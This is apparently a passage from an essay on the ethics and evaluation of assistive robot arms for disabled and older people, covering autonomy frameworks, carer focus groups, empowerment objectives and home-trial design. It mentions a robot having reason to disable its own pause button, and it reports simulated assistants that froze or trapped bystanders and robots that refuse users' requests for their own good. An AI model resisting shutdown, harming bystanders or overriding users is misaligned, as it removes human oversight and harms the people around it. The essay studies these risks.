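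Ruth still needs a veto over what the robot does. Nanavati and colleagues report that users want to be able to stop a robot at any time. Heitzig and Potham's robot sometimes has a reason to disable its pause button, so the stop control has to be something the robot can't learn to change, and Ruth has to be able to work it herself. The robot in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* had a stop button on its head, where a researcher or caregiver could press it. The user could switch off his gesture commands by voice. During the study, a steering error brought the arm into contact with his torso without injuring him.

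### Autonomy, enablement and safety

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) sets out an ethical framework for Care-O-bot, a wheeled robot with an arm that a European project adapted for older people living alone. The framework is meant for people who are frail but can make their own decisions. It lists six values that the design should promote: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy should normally take priority.

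Their reason is that an older person is no less an adult than a younger one. Nobody stops a forty-year-old from taking up a sport that causes bruises. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walker, the robot should let her get up and let her switch off its reminders about the walker. But a robot should refuse an order to drop its user over a balcony, because it can't tell whether the person giving the order is in a fit state to decide.

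Enablement, or having the means to carry out one's choices, is harder to reconcile with autonomy. Care-O-bot could fetch a woman's drink, or it could refuse so that she walks to the kitchen and keeps her strength up. Sorell and Draper suggest that the answer may depend on what she agreed to when the robot arrived. If she accepted a robot that would sometimes refuse, its refusal need not violate her autonomy.

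This works only if the agreement was free. In focus groups that the same two researchers ran later, one family carer proposed that users sign a form accepting the robot instead of moving into a care home. A signature on those terms is weak evidence of what the person wants. Ruth also can't know, when she agrees, which afternoons her shoulders will ache, so she should be able to leave the therapy setting when she likes, even if she promised to stick with it.

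*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on the focus groups. The 123 participants, in 21 groups across France, the Netherlands and the UK, were older people, family carers and paid carers. They discussed fictional users in situations where the six values conflict, and they generally gave autonomy priority over everything except protection from serious harm.

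They also thought a robot should have less freedom than a human carer to persuade the user. They approved of coaxing and bargaining by humans, but worried that a machine could repeat itself until the user gave in. Some of the human tactics were no more honest than a covert nudge. One participant suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that a man who didn't want to join an online fishing forum would see it. A robot that learned persuasion from people would learn this too, so it should have to say what it is trying to get the person to do, as well as having a limit on how often it may raise a subject.

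### The relative who wants more protection

Louis, one of the fictional users, is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he recently lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns looking after him, and have since taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame. They want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but Louis refuses because he doesn't want them rushing round every time.

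Most people in every group felt that the robot should eventually call for help, even if Louis didn't want it to. The usual compromise was a delay to give him time to get up. Louis could choose its length, within narrow limits, and say who got the call, but he couldn't switch the alert off. Participants were more protective of his freedom to play online poker, which his family also wanted to stop. They didn't think carers were entitled to block a choice about how he lived just because it cost money.

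The delay is a good default. A permanent alert is harder to reconcile with Sorell and Draper's framework, which generally puts the burden of proof on carers who want to overrule an older person. The participants were also judging a fictional man, and none of them had to live with the alert. It might be better for the robot to ask Louis whether he wants help and call someone if he doesn't answer. That would get him help when he is unconscious or confused without overruling him the rest of the time.

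Louis's daughters-in-law have a legitimate complaint, since they did the nursing. It entitles them to tell him what help they are willing to give and to ask for something in return. One paid carer in the groups said that without the alert, they could no longer support him at home. That may be honest, but it is also a threat from people he depends on. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar dispute between a mother recovering from a stroke and a son who wants a robot to monitor her. They call it paternalistic for the robot to send him alerts without her consent, but they leave open what should happen if mother and son can't agree.

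If Ruth's sister wanted the arm to report every spill, the designers could easily add a safety term to the score and let the sister set its weight. She would then overrule Ruth without Ruth knowing that they disagreed. Ruth should instead receive her sister's wish as a request, which she can accept or refuse.

### Other people in the home

A robot can also make life harder for someone other than its user without anybody asking it to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measured how often this happens in simulation. In a five-by-five grid, a user and a bystander each walked towards changing goals, while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. One version of the assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal. The bystander counted as disempowered if their actions had less influence than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

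They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Effective empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

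The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. The paper suggests that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements got in the way of the user's goal. The other assistant already assumed that bystanders move at random, so it had less to gain from stopping them. This result favours option-count objectives, though a rate of 27% is still concerning.

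The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there because freeing them didn't help the user. On a Thursday, a friend who also uses a wheelchair could get stuck behind a chair that Ruth's robot leaves in place because moving it wouldn't help Ruth.

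These percentages don't carry over to real homes. They count any loss of influence, however small, and the simulation looked only three steps ahead. It also estimated influence by letting everyone move at random, which real people don't do.

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's influence to the score. The researchers tried this on 110 further layouts. In 106, an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. Giving both people equal weight raised the bystander's influence in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. For Ruth, that would mean the arm helped her less whenever someone else was present.

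Heitzig and Potham weight people unequally instead, with a formula that favours whoever has least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$I_h$ is each person's goal-attainment power, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours people with less power. With $\xi$ set to 1, two bits for Ruth and six for her aide give a total of 1.91. An extra bit for Ruth raises the total to 2.83, while an extra bit for the aide raises it only to 1.96. If Ruth instead lost a tenth of a bit, no gain for the aide could bring the total back to 1.91.

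That protects Ruth in her own kitchen, but the person with the least power doesn't always have the best claim to the robot's help. If a friend brought a toddler, who might well have the least power in the room, the robot would gain most by bringing the biscuits down to the toddler's height, even if the parents objected. The formula also gives the aide very little protection, although the kitchen is her workplace. Some of the paid carers in Draper and Sorell's groups worried that a robot would be used to monitor them.

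A simpler rule would extend the item-by-item floor to everyone in the home. The robot must not block a doorway, hold anyone in place, or move things out of reach of someone who could reach them before. When two people want incompatible things, it should ask them. This rule doesn't cover harm by omission, such as leaving the friend stuck behind the chair, so visitors also need a way to ask the robot for help.

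### A test in people's homes

To find out which design serves Ruth best, researchers would have to let her live with more than one. Comparing designs within the same person suits disabled people because they differ so much from one another. Nanavati and colleagues point out that statistical methods for single-participant trials could make home studies more rigorous. Such studies would also correct an imbalance, since half of the papers Nanavati's team reviewed had no disabled participants.

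In a trial for one user, the arm could switch between a pure option count and named activities with a floor, with the same veto in both. The trial could have six pairs of two-week periods, 24 weeks in all, with a coin toss deciding which setting came first in each pair. If the settings were equally good, the chance of the same one doing better in all six pairs would be $2 \times (1/2)^6$, or about 3%. The researchers would ignore the first few days of each period, while Ruth got used to the change. She would notice how the arm behaved, but the person recording her ratings needn't know which setting was on.

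They would calculate the option count for each period and set it beside four other measures:

- COPM ratings of activities that Ruth chose before the trial, with a fresh interview at the end
- NASA-TLX workload after two regular tasks, plus an evening rating of how tired she is
- a diary of what she took part in, with whom, and whether she did it herself or directed someone else
- her prediction, before certain tasks, of whether she will succeed, which they can compare with what happens

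The results could count against either side. If the option count rose by two bits and nothing else changed, it would be a poor proxy for help. If new activities appeared in the diary during the option-count periods and Ruth added them to her list at the final interview, supporters of option counting could claim to have found something that the first interview missed. If her COPM ratings rose while the diary stayed the same, she might be rating the robot generously or doing the same things with less trouble. The workload scores would help to distinguish these two explanations.

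Two weeks is too short to measure some effects, such as whether a friendship revives. Lost skills are a separate problem, because a skill lost in one period stays lost in the next and makes the comparison unfair. Studying these effects requires a second trial with more people and periods of several months. The researchers should also decide in advance what happens when a trial ends. Schulz's care-home residents may have suffered when their visits stopped, so Ruth should be able to keep the arm, in whichever setting she prefers.

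### What current home studies measure

Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, set out a more modest study in Switzerland. Up to 15 people with tetraplegia, meaning paralysis that affects all four limbs, will each use a wheelchair-mounted arm for six days where they live. The protocol contains no results yet. The arm will pass as feasible if it meets three conditions:

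- participants complete at least two of three tasks (picking something up, drinking and pushing a button) in at least 70% of attempts
- they rate its usability at the equivalent of 68 or more on a common 100-point scale
- they don't report an excessive workload on the NASA-TLX

These are sensible requirements for a prototype, since an arm has to manage basic tasks like delivering a drink before it can improve someone's social life. But a robot could meet all three without affecting anything the user cares about. The study uses a version of the COPM with ten preset activities that earlier research identified as important to people with tetraplegia. The preset list makes the answers easier to compare, but it removes the step in which each person says what matters to them. Participants also fill in the second questionnaire two days after the arm has gone, so it isn't clear whether they will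 be rating life with it or without it.

The study doesn't assign participants at random. The comparison group is people who can't use the robot arm, for instance because it doesn't fit their wheelchair, and they complete only the first set of questionnaires. Fosbrooke and colleagues acknowledge that six days can't show lasting effects and suggest two or three weeks for a later trial. They also expect the arm to save caregivers' time, which has a clear economic value. But making saved time the robot's objective would favour doing everything for Ruth.

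*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* comes closer in one respect, because one of its tasks was the user's own idea. The user, a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years, wanted to photograph his aquarium. Over 12 days he steered the robot through 11 tasks, each of which took about 2 to 12.5 minutes. With practice, he drank from a cup about 33 seconds faster each day. Fetching a drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in his one attempt without assistance and an average of 517 seconds in two attempts with it.

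The researchers introduced the assistance late in the study, after days of practice, so practice may explain part of that difference. Randomizing which periods included the assistance would have separated the two effects. The researchers also set up each task, including opening the camera app and putting the tablet in the gripper. The study therefore shows what he could do with the robot, but not what he would have done with it on an ordinary day. The paper mentions several other home robot deployments from 2024 and 2025 that lasted more than a day, so longer trials are becoming practical.

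*Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a case study of a four-legged robot that one man steered at home. He used it to fetch an apple, heat food in a microwave and plug in his wheelchair, among other things. Besides measuring mental load, the researchers asked whether he would prefer help from the robot or from a human. Ruth's trial should include that question for each activity, since she may want the robot for the phone and the aide for the jumper.

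Keeping continuous records for six weeks is also feasible, at least with a simpler machine. In *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026), people took home a small social robot that guided them through four therapy exercises a week. The robot gave no physical help. The system automatically recorded people's answers, when the robot was switched on or off, and every change of settings. In Ruth's kitchen, a record of settings would show which days she took the coffee-making back from the robot, and the therapist could ask her why.
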